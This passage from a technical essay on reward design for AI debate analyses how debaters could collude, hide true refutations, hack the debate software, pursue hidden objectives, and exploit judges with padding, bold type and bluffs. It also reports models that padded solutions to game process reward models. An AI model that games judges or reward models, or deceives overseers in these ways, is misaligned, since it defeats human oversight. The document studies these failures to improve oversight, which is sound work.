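A penalty slightly above 0.1 is enough if the judge misses one late argument in five, but if it misses four in five, the penalty has to exceed 1.6, which is more than Bob could win in the whole debate. The program would also have to credit the penalty to Alice to keep the rewards constant-sum, which would give her a reason to accuse Bob of lateness whenever she could. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, but this has the same weakness because the proposer would gain by calling every critique spurious.

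#### Committing to a position

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a rule that is easier to enforce. Before the speeches begin, their critic has to say whether it agrees with the proposer's answer, and neither debater may change position during the debate. The critic therefore couldn't pretend to agree and then attack in its final turn, and a program can check the declared position without understanding the argument. But the critic could still declare disagreement, give a vague reason and save its specific objection for the end.

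Elasky and colleagues also had both sides speak simultaneously in each of two rounds. Leaving out these rounds, so that the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening position, made no measurable difference to how well the judge did. If the same held after training, a designer could prevent delay by allowing one critique and no later speeches. However, they tested prompted models and trained none of them, so the critics had no chance to learn the advantage of saving an objection. Allowing only one critique would also leave that critique unanswered.

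## What happens when the debaters' rewards stop summing to zero

Under speaker-only change rewards, both debaters earned more when Bob held back a sound refutation. The same rule can also keep a debate from reaching a conclusion. Suppose Alice has a proof that would bring the judge to 0.9 and leave Bob with no reply. She also has a supply of weaker arguments, each of which brings the judge to 0.7, and Bob has a reply to each that brings the judge down to 0.3. After each turn, the debate stops with probability p.

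When the judge is at 0.3 and it is Alice's turn, the proof earns her 0.6, but she can earn nothing more after it. A weak argument earns her 0.4 and leaves the proof available for her next turn, which she reaches with probability (1 − p)². Postponing the proof pays if

0.4 + 0.6(1 − p)² > 0.6,

which is true whenever p is below about 0.42. She faces the same choice on every turn, so she never gives the proof, and the verdict depends on who happened to speak last. Bob also does better this way, because he earns 0.4 for each reply and would earn nothing after the proof.

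Neither debater has a reason to resign, because both earn their rewards from the swings that Irving and colleagues treated as a sign of failure.

A myopic Alice would give the proof at once, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. A far-sighted Alice would do the same if each debater's gain were the other's loss, because her total would then depend on the final verdict and the debate might stop before her next turn. The quarrel goes on endlessly only if the learner looks ahead and the total reward grows as the quarrel continues.

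A zero-sum reward supports the argument for honesty in three ways. It gives debaters a motive to expose every flaw, it guarantees that they can't both gain by prolonging the dispute, and it gives the game a single value. This example removes the first two. Kovařík and Carey use the third to simplify the choice of answers. A debater can replace the whole arguing stage with one number for each pair of answers, so choosing an answer becomes a game played on a table of numbers. If the total reward varies, there may be no single number for each pair, and a debater would have to guess which equilibrium will follow.

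Later theory still uses zero-sum games. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. This standard is hard to meet even in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value, and a protocol can fail it in more ways when their values can differ.

### Rewarding both debaters for seeming honest

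Irving and colleagues advised against rewarding both debaters when both are honest, an obvious remedy for the apparent danger of training a system to be as convincing as possible. Their reason was that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the training would also reward consistent lies that the judge takes for honesty.

For example, suppose Alice gives a false answer and Bob knows the flaw. If he says nothing, the judge stays at 0.5. If he exposes the flaw, his final-verdict reward is 0.9. Now suppose each debater also gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever the judge believes both are honest.

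| | Bob's reward | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bob exposes the flaw | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob stays silent | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Bob stays silent. He and Alice don't need to have agreed on anything, because silence is simply his best reply.

Irving and colleagues also describe how a debate could stop being zero-sum without any change to the rules. A strong enough Alice might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. Bob could win by pointing out the attempt, but he would have no reason to once the hack had worked.

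Even when the rewards sum to zero, the debaters' goals may not be opposed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers debaters that argue well but also pursue hidden objectives through how they build their arguments. The paper points out that rewarding a debater for stating probabilities close to those of a trusted reference is not enough in general to prevent this, because the gain from the hidden objective may outweigh the reward for accuracy. If both debaters had the same hidden objective, they could both gain from the same transcript whatever their official scores were.

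An experiment by Kenton and colleagues nearly tests whether opposed rewards break up collusion. They prompted Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to steer a weakened judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice whenever she was wrong. At first Alice jumped to her answers without explanation, and Bob often missed blatant errors or accepted openly flawed mathematics. But the rewards were still opposed, and with training Alice began to ignore her prompt and solve the problems. Her peak accuracy roughly matched that of debates without the misleading prompts, but the judge did worse because Bob kept inventing errors.

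This is only modest evidence for opposed rewards. An Alice given the same kind of prompt but no opponent also learned to ignore the prompt when her reward depended only on the judge. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test, and a habit learned in training could be much harder to remove.

### A reason to let debaters concede

A drawback of opposed rewards is that a critic rewarded with 1 − r never gains by admitting that a solution is correct. In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the default prompt called Bob, the critic, an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. Another version told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice, and after training he behaved the same way under both prompts.

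In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes a scoring rule that makes conceding worthwhile. He assumes that for every bad argument, including a bad refutation, someone can explain to the judge why it is bad. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns until the debate stops at random or neither has more to say. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody were going to refute it. If it looks like a decisive refutation of the previous statement, the speaker gets 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing statement scores 0.

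In his example, somebody asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found.

| Turn | Statement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob: your next apartment may not allow pets, so buy donuts for your colleagues | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | Alice: your friend Sally would take the kitten, and your colleagues avoid donuts | +1 | −2 |
| 4 | Bob concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −1 | −1 |

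Each convincing refutation lowers the combined score by one point. Both debaters lose points in a long quarrel under this rule, whereas they would both gain from it under speaker-only change rewards.

#### Why losing one point is not enough

Suppose the opponent has just refuted Alice, and she has no honest answer. She can concede, which scores 0, or she can offer a spurious refutation. Assume that the spurious one always convinces the judge at first, and that Bob always exposes it if he gets another turn. If exposure costs her L points, the spurious refutation earns her on average

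1 − L(1 − p),

where p is again the probability that the debate stops after a turn.

| Penalty L | Average score for lying | With p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2p − 1 | −0.8 |

With a penalty of 1, lying beats conceding for any p above zero, because the debate may stop before Bob can answer. With a penalty of 2, conceding is better when p is below one half.

Raising the stakes for both sides wouldn't have the same effect. If a refutation earned its speaker L points and took L points from the opponent, the lie would earn L − L(1 − p) = Lp, which is still positive. No zero-sum version of this score deters the lie, so to deter it, a refutation has to take more points from the liar than it gives to the refuter.

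The version with a penalty of 1 is a change reward, added to one debater's score and subtracted from the other's, for a judge whose opinion is always 0 or 1. The points cancel in the same way, so a debater's total depends only on whose statement is unrefuted when the debate stops. The p that Alice earns by lying is her chance of making the last statement. Demski's rule keeps this change reward and also subtracts one point from a debater for each of their statements that the opponent refutes.

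#### Cumulative scores and one reply of foresight

The penalty depends on adding up scores over the debate. If the reward were a single verdict, a debater who had lied and was losing would have every reason to defend the lie, however small the chance of success. Under Demski's scoring, she can't recover the points she has already lost. Conceding and lying therefore each earn the same late in the debate as they did at the start, so having lied once gives her no reason to lie again.

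Demski also points out that a statement's score depends only on how the judge rates that statement and the next one. Training therefore doesn't need to reward plans that run over many turns, but it does have to account for one reply. Fully myopic training would give a debater 1 point for a spurious refutation without deducting the 2 points it loses when the reply refutes it. The training code has to subtract those 2 points from the refuted statement's score, not from the score of whatever the debater says afterwards.

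This is slightly better for preparatory turns than a change reward. Bob's question about what "works" means would earn 0 instead of a negative reward. But he would still have no reason to ask it unless he looked far enough ahead to count the refutation it makes possible.

### Fines that silence true refutations

Vojtěch Kovařík, co-author of the 2019 model of debate, had argued in July 2020 that debate needs fully opposed rewards, and Demski quotes his argument. In Kovařík's example, Bob can point out a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Doing so improves his chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose Bob would win half the time if he said nothing, and that the 5% means 5 percentage points, gained when the judge is not confused.

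| What a confused judge means | Bob stays silent | Bob points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A draw, worth one half to each | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both debaters lose | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

Here, a sensible-sounding rule that penalises both sides for an inconclusive debate leads Bob to hide a real flaw. Kovařík expected almost any departure from zero-sum rewards to create a similar conflict between pointing out the opponent's flaws and protecting the debaters' combined reward.

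Demski's fine creates this conflict too. Let f be the chance that Alice answers Bob's refutation convincingly if the debate continues. If Bob counts his own statement and her reply, refuting is worth

1 − 2(1 − p)f

to him, and conceding is worth 0. With p = 0.1, he speaks only if f is below about 0.56. The formula is the same for a true refutation and a spurious one, so the rule sets a threshold and does nothing else to tell them apart. It works if lies are usually above the threshold and true refutations usually below it. A larger fine would deter more lies, but it would also silence more true refutations. If a refuted debater lost 3 points, the threshold would fall to about 0.37.

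Demski informally reaches the similar condition that convincing lies should be more than twice as hard to produce as convincing truths. Ideally, he wants this to hold even between the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation, which is a demanding condition when the judge is weaker than both debaters.

#### Two equilibria that look alike

The risk of speaking also depends on how the opponent behaves. If both debaters are honest, a true refutation is safe because the opponent concedes instead of inventing an answer, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if every statement has a spurious refutation that would convince the judge, and opponents use these refutations, no statement is safe. Demski compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by harming the other, although both would do better if neither did. A debater can gain 1 point at any time by making the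 opponent lose 2. Unlike the prisoners, the debaters take turns and can leave, so resigning at once is the sensible choice.

Honest debaters also resign at once when they have nothing to correct, so a developer can't tell from early concessions whether training has produced honesty or fear of spurious refutations. Short debates give the model little practice at the later turns, where it would have to refute dishonest objections. This is close to the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies.

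One commenter raised a common worry, that debaters might collude if the game isn't zero-sum. Demski replied that this anthropomorphises the training process, since players trained myopically on a Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal always earns more, learn to betray. He allowed that a model might develop goals of its own and collude to serve them. His reply addresses bargains in which one debater gives up reward now for a favour later, but not the silence in the calculation above, because Bob keeps quiet for the sake of his own score and looks only one reply ahead.

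#### Shah's reply and Demski's concession

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the DeepMind debate experiments, asked in the comments why the score needed to be non-zero-sum. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that a dishonest debater can't rebut, and the debate is long enough to get there, an honest debater wins under an ordinary reward based on the final verdict. A dishonest debater may keep arguing, but that doesn't change the equilibrium if they still lose.

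Demski worried about a liar who can always find another convincing reply, so that whoever speaks last wins. Shah answered that in this case no scoring rule based on the judge could make honesty the only equilibrium. Every statement, honest or not, would convince the judge and have a convincing refutation, and the debaters could not tell from the game whether their own statements were honest. He also thought the fine could do harm. Alice might open with a lie, and Bob would concede because he expected a spurious answer to his true refutation. With a zero-sum reward, he would at least try to refute the lie.

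Demski then fell back on the possibility that a convincing lie always exists but is harder to find than an honest refutation. Models in training would learn honesty first, and small steps towards lying would fail. He saw that this weakened his own case, because the fine was meant to stop debaters from arguing dishonestly forever, and a debater who struggles to find lies can't do that anyway. In the end he thought the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his scoring to be useful, and he added a note to the post conceding that it gave little argument for preferring a non-zero-sum score.

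The derivation of the fine is still correct under its own assumptions, but the exchange undermines the idea that debate could otherwise work under them.

Demski had another reason for wanting both players to be honest, which the exchange barely discussed. If developers had a tool that could detect deliberate lying inside a model, they could penalise the lying directly. He argued that this might stall ordinary debate, where the second player is supposed to find a plausible lie once the first has given the best answer. His argument applies to debates with assigned sides and to critics who must always attack, but not to the original game, where both debaters may give the same answer. Any such penalty also has to outweigh whatever the model gains by misreporting, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* observes about accuracy rewards.

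### Recent proposals and tests

Some recent work gives debaters partly shared goals, but most of it prompts models instead of training them. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters in preliminary runs that allowed draws, and those runs did no better than training Alice without a critic. This is some evidence against allowing draws, though preliminary runs can't show whether the draws caused the result.

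Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that competition is the problem. They compare competitive debate, consensus-seeking debate and a collaborative version in which both debaters share the aim of informing the judge. In their theory, the reward for a collaborative message m at round t is

I(Y; m | X₀, M⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾),

which measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the true answer Y, given the starting information X₀ and the earlier messages M⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.

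They prove that competitive debate is not guaranteed to improve on a judge who hears no debate, because it has a "babbling" equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. They also rank collaborative debate at least as high as consensus-seeking debate, and both at least as high as competitive debate. But the ranking compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibria of the other two. The babbling result also treats messages as cheap talk, meaning statements that debaters can make without direct penalty whether or not they are true. The original case for debate assumes that the judge can check a statement once the argument has become narrow enough. With such a judge, Bob gains by naming a real flaw, so babbling is no longer his best reply.

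The collaborative reward would also be hard to use in training because computing it requires the true answer. Rewarding both debaters for how far a message moves the judge would avoid that requirement, but it would again reward swings in the judge's opinion. Even with the true answer, the collaborative reward has the same weakness as other per-turn rewards. In the debate about switches that are equally likely to be on or off, the debaters would earn nothing for revealing any switch except the last.

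The experiments are more favourable to collaboration. Chen, Niu and colleagues had six pairs of language models look for mistakes in other models' answers. They scored the results with F2, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, the share of mistakes caught. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the pair's better model working alone on four of the six pairs, and its debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Collaborative debate was the only version whose average beat the better single model. However, the collaborative prompts also asked debaters to provide quotations that a program could check, look for weaknesses in their own claims, and rate their confidence. Any of these could account for part of the gain. The debaters also had no rewards to learn from, so the results show how models respond to being told to cooperate, not what they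 would do to earn a shared reward.

#### Critics that may agree

Elasky and colleagues compared consultancy, in which a proposer defends its answer to a judge, with debate, which adds a critic that may agree with the proposer. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly because the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. The judge rejected correct answers about as often as without the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and debate made no difference.

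When these untrained critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers and seldom invented objections to correct ones. Kenton and colleagues' trained critic made the opposite mistake. The freedom to agree may explain part of the difference, but so may the lack of training, since no reward pushed the untrained critics toward agreeing or objecting.

The team has also described a mixed reward it wants to use in training. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise. On questions without a known answer, the judge would have to decide whether they are wrong. The next table shows Bob's choice under invented probabilities, with every gain or loss worth 1 point. With a constant-sum reward, Bob's expected reward is the probability that the judge rejects Alice's solution.

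| Alice's solution | Chance of rejection if Bob objects | Chance of rejection if Bob agrees | Constant-sum: object or agree | Mixed: object or agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 or 0.05 | −0.40 or −0.05 |
| Wrong, clear flaw | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 or 0.20 | +0.60 or −0.20 |
| Wrong, flaw hard to explain | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 or 0.20 | −0.30 or −0.20 |

With the constant-sum reward, Bob objects every time, even to the correct solution. With the mixed reward, he confirms the correct solution and objects to the one with a clear flaw, as a designer would want. But he also endorses the wrong solution whose flaw is hard to explain, and the judge then accepts it 80% of the time instead of 65%. This is Kovařík's objection again, and it affects the cases where a weak judge most needs a critic.

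The mixed reward also gives Alice odd incentives. She gets nothing for a correct solution that Bob confirms, or for a wrong one that Bob endorses and the judge accepts. She gains only when Bob objects and the judge sides with her. A far-sighted Alice might therefore write correct solutions that look wrong, so that Bob raises an objection she can defeat.

The penalty for being wrong together addresses a real problem. In an earlier study, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong. Reading the debate strengthened this tendency. But a judge who endorses the wrong answer won't impose the penalty. In the last row of the table, Bob's expected penalty for agreeing is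 0.20 because the judge notices the error one time in five. If the judge never noticed, the expected penalty would be zero, and Bob would object only when he expected to win more than half the time.

Another debate researcher objected that a critic free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent, and that oversight methods need to be tested with someone trying to mislead the judge. The team accepted that its version isn't adversarial and said it hopes to train debaters under both the mixed reward and a zero-sum one.

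## Padding, emphasis and length

A debater can also gain by saying more without adding anything relevant. Some rules give more reward for extra turns even when those turns change nobody's mind. Some judges find long or forceful statements more convincing, and a debater can exploit that under any rule, including one that rewards only the final verdict. A designer can fix the reward rule by changing its formula, but the judge's preferences are harder to correct.

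### Extra turns that earn a reward

Suppose the judge gives Alice's side a probability of 0.3 and neither debater has anything useful left to say. In the holiday debate, Alice would resign. But if both debaters receive level rewards, she gets another 0.3 for every further turn, so she pads the debate by listing summer temperatures in Alaska. Bob gets 0.7 for each of those turns and has no reason to object. Six empty turns give Alice 1.8, twice what she would get for one turn in which the judge gave her side 0.9.

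The next table shows what each debater earns from one extra turn that leaves the judge at 0.3.

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | 0 |
| Level, both paid | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Level minus one half, both paid | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Level rewards for both debaters are constant-sum only if the debaters can't affect the number of turns. If they can, both gain from a longer debate, and the one who is ahead may even avoid winning outright. For example, if the program stops the debate once the judge reaches 0.95, Bob earns 0.95 for a statement that ends the debate immediately, but 1.4 for two more turns at 0.7.

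Subtracting one half from every reading makes the rewards cancel on each turn, and Alice now wants to stop. But she would also abandon some arguments worth finishing. If the next three readings would be 0 and the fourth 0.9, she would lose 1.5 and then gain 0.4, so she does better to resign, even though the judge would have ended up on her side. A change reward gives her 0.6 for the same argument and nothing for filler. It gives her no reason to stop talking, but subtracting a small amount from her reward each turn and adding it to her opponent's would give her one.

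*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that, for any kind of learner, repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate like this, although it can still change which runs training favours.

### Reasoning models that padded their solutions

The closest evidence on how language models respond to such rewards comes from training on mathematics. The model writes its solution in steps, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen2 model using the sum of these scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji. In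 one example, the last few steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, but the whole solution scored 146. Accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%.

The empty steps worked for the same reason as Alice's extra turns at 0.3. Any score above zero, even a low one, adds to the total.

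Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can never add reward. The other, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. Using both brought accuracy to 31.4%, slightly above training on the final answer alone. In tests on artificially padded solutions, the padded version could still score higher under a fixed penalty per step, because a step's score can be larger than the penalty.

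Despite its name, Delta subtracts in the opposite direction from a change reward, so the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score, whatever comes later. In a debate, a far-sighted learner trained with Delta would get credit for each statement equal to the judge's belief right after it. A myopic learner gets the same credit under the level reward, which made Alice choose the flourish in the sorting debate. Delta would therefore stop rewarding padding, but it would again reward statements for the first impression they make on the judge.

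#### Minimums and averages

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training on summed step scores collapsed after 25 updates. Their scoring model gave higher scores to steps that discussed the problem than to steps that tried to solve it, so the model being trained learned to discuss without solving. When they instead valued each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which adding steps can't raise, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

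At about update 270, however, the model began giving empty answers or writing "Thank you." The scoring model reads from left to right, so it rated these openings highly without taking into account that nothing followed. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main runs stable. In another run with heavier step rewards, the model started padding correct solutions with long repetitions, which the answer checker didn't detect, and training collapsed within five updates.

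Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of one reward on the share of steps that the scoring model marked correct, and the model being trained began splitting simple operations into many small steps. If three steps out of four are correct, the share is 0.75. Splitting each correct step into ten raises it to 30 out of 31, or 0.97, without fixing the mistake. Under another rule, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

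An average-level reward would have a similar weakness in debate. If the judge's confidence in Alice's answer is 0.8 after her claim and will fall to 0.2 once Bob responds, her average is 0.5. If she can insert three turns of filler before Bob's response, with the judge still at 0.8, her average rises to 0.68.

More recent methods avoid adding up raw scores. *SHAPE* (2026), the closest to a change reward, rewards each segment of a solution by how much that segment raises an estimate of the model's progress, with a discount that depends on length. It reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scoring model only to find the first error in a failed solution. The correct steps before that error together earn one fixed bonus, however many there are.

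#### How far the comparison carries

The arithmetic of sums and averages applies to any learner that can choose how many steps to take. But most debate experiments fix the number of turns, so padding would more likely appear as extra claims within a turn. The opponent can also tell the judge that a statement is empty, but this deters padding only if the debater loses reward when the judge agrees. With speaker-only level rewards, the debater keeps the reward already received for that turn.

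Debate is more exposed in other ways. The process reward models had learned to recognise correct steps, and many of the experiments also rewarded known correct answers, which a debate doesn't have. Gao and colleagues' model still learned to pad.

### Judges who reward length and emphasis

In the debate training at Google DeepMind, the reward came from the final verdict and the number of turns was fixed, so the reward rule gave no reason to add turns. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic still padded its critiques, which grew much longer, and it soon won on almost all prompts. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards verbose text in the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

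They then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, while leaving Alice's solution unrestricted. The prompt stated the limit, and the program subtracted a penalty proportional to the excess. This restored the balance between the debaters, and training went similarly under all three limits.

The critic then found other ways to impress the judge. With 150 words, it became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. With the weakened judge, it put its bluffs in bold and capital letters. When Alice had a rebuttal, she did the same and added accusations against Bob. The critic trained by Wells and colleagues also relied on repetition and emotional language. Kenton and colleagues describe these habits from reading transcripts and didn't measure how much the bold type itself affected the verdicts.

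Bob also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won him a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. His reward was his share of the votes, so each vote was worth 0.125. If the reward had depended on the majority decision, most of these complaints would have earned him nothing. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy, but it also rewards debaters for raising small doubts.

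#### What a word limit costs

Kenton and colleagues say the limits sometimes leave a critique too short to explain a subtle error in enough depth, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and they hope for stronger judges or less restrictive rules.

A word limit could also affect which errors Alice makes. If Bob has 100 words, an error that takes 300 words to explain is safer for her than one he can show in a sentence. She doesn't have to plan this, because training will reinforce whichever errors go unrefuted.

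More turns might make up for fewer words. Irving and colleagues argue that debaters can shorten even a long chain of reasoning by repeatedly choosing which half to dispute, as in the earlier debate about the sum of N numbers. But this method needs several exchanges, and Bob spoke only once in DeepMind's main experiments. It also assumes Bob can tell which half contains the error.

#### Tastes differ between judges

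People may also favour the longer side. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants each judge one debate about a detective story. In most debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by using a style such as wordiness, jargon or fallacious reasoning. Across all the styles, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

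Even that estimate combines padding with added content, because the wordy version also included another supporting reason. The opponent's speeches were unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent couldn't object to the extra words. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one of six language models. All of this could make the effect larger than in an ordinary debate. On the other hand, a prompt produced these styles, and a model trained against human judges might find more persuasive ones.

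Noticing the style seemed to help. Participants who correctly identified which side was using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Only 30% of participants identified the side correctly.

Language model judges vary more. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers after telling them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers. All five language model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were biased against padding and often switched away from the better answer when it was padded. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred expanded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All of these judges usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one left something out.

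A designer therefore can't assume that the critic in DeepMind's runs would have padded its critiques for a different judge. But a judge that penalizes padding may have other weaknesses. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone than the older ones. An emotional tone can also hurt the side that uses it. The study also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

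Irrelevant cues often moved the probabilities that typed decision models gave without changing their verdicts. With a fake citation, an emotional tone, a claimed majority or a change of order, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. This is a drawback for using these models to set per-turn rewards, although they take little compute and give a probability directly. If debaters were rewarded for the change in probability after each turn, they would be rewarded for these shifts, which would not affect a reward based only on winning or losing.

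### Many weak claims against one short reply

Padding can also work as a defence. A judge who scores each turn by itself gives credit for every claim that nobody has answered yet, and making a claim usually takes fewer words than refuting it. Suppose Alice makes eight weak claims in one turn, and each adds 0.05 to the judge's belief in her side. Bob needs 50 words to refute a claim and has 150, so he can refute only three of them.

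| | Before Alice speaks | After Alice's turn | After Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weak claims, three refuted | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One sound claim that Bob can't refute | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Alice gets a higher reward for the weak claims than for the sound one, even after Bob has used all his words. A speaker-only change reward gives her 0.4 for the weak claims. Subtracting Bob's gains leaves her with 0.25, still more than the 0.2 for the sound claim. The change reward can't correct this because the final verdict is wrong. The judge counts five claims as true only because Bob ran out of words.

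A stricter word limit for both sides would help only if it reduced Alice's claims more than Bob's replies. DeepMind's limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to her solution, so in principle she could have made more claims there than Bob had room to answer. Kenton and colleagues don't report that she did.

#### One refuted point is enough

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a rule that removes this advantage. To win, a debater only has to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made, so each claim a debater adds gives the opponent another chance to win. Competitive debating instead penalises speakers who leave points unanswered, which means extra claims create more work for the opponent.

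For example, suppose Bob has a 20% chance of being able to refute any given claim, independently of the others. If Alice makes one claim, it survives 80% of the time. If she makes eight and a single refutation loses her the debate, she survives only 17% of the time. Under this rule, Bob's 150 words are more than enough, because one refutation takes 50. Irving and colleagues need the rule anyway to keep debates short, since it lets the debaters follow the most contentious point and ignore the rest.

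Valuing a solution by its lowest-scoring step works in much the same way. Judging by the "Thank you" answers, Alice might get around this rule by saying nothing definite, which would leave Bob no weak claim to attack. The judge must therefore also expect her to support her answer, and must let Bob win by pointing out that she hasn't.

Judges may find the rule unnatural. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge still believes the convincing one. Irving and colleagues suggest explicitly instructing judges to follow the rule, but a judge who scores each statement as it arrives will already have given credit for both points.

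The rule is also too harsh on arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Say five independent witnesses support Alice, and each is right 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, they together make her claim about 88% likely. If Bob shows that one witness saw nothing, the other four still make it about 84% likely, so he shouldn't win. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker overstated it. They caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the proposal would need testing.

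DeepMind came close to the one-point rule by prompting Bob to find the single error that changed the outcome, explain it and stop. But the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. A solution can reach the right answer despite a real mistake, so refuting one step didn't settle the debate. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than checking one error.

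## Rewarding each turn by the final verdict

A designer can credit each statement separately without asking the judge to score it. The program keeps the earlier debate fixed, has the debater write several alternative next statements, and continues the debate from each one to the end. It then compares the final verdicts. Since the alternatives share everything that came before, any difference between the verdicts comes from the statement itself or from luck.

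Suppose Alice has claimed that a bridge can carry heavy lorries. Bob speaks second and fourth in a four-turn debate, and he samples four possible replies. The table gives invented numbers for the judge's belief in Bob's side.

| Bob's reply at turn 2 | Right after the reply | After Alice's answer | Final verdict | Final verdict minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer once lost his licence | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
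| Bridges of this type have collapsed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| What load did the calculation assume? | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| The last inspection was ten years ago | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The attack on the engineer gets the higher immediate score, but it fails when Alice says that a second engineer checked the figures. The question about the load looks weak at first, and Alice's answer that the calculation assumed 20 tonnes even sounds reassuring. But Bob can then point out that the law allows 40-tonne lorries on that road.

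The four final verdicts have a mean of 0.4. Training makes a reply more likely if its verdict is above the mean and less likely if it is below, so the question becomes more likely and the other three replies less likely. The immediate scores have a mean of 0.575, with the attack 0.125 above it and the question 0.175 below, so training on them would wrongly make the attack more likely and the question less likely.

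Subtracting the mean removes the part of the verdict that Bob's choice didn't affect, such as how strong Alice's claim was to begin with, without changing which reply scores highest. The debaters are still rewarded only by the final verdict, so their rewards stay constant-sum.

The rollouts have to run to the end of the debate. If the program stopped them after Alice's answer and scored them by the judge's opinion at that point, the remarks about collapsed bridges and the old inspection would score higher.

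Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) directly compared immediate and forward-looking rewards in *CollabLLM*, though for an assistant helping a user rather than for two debaters. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with another model playing the user. On document editing, they rewarded some versions for the immediate response and others for how the conversation stood after one, two or three more simulated turns. The forward-looking versions produced better documents in shorter conversations, and looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between quality and computation.

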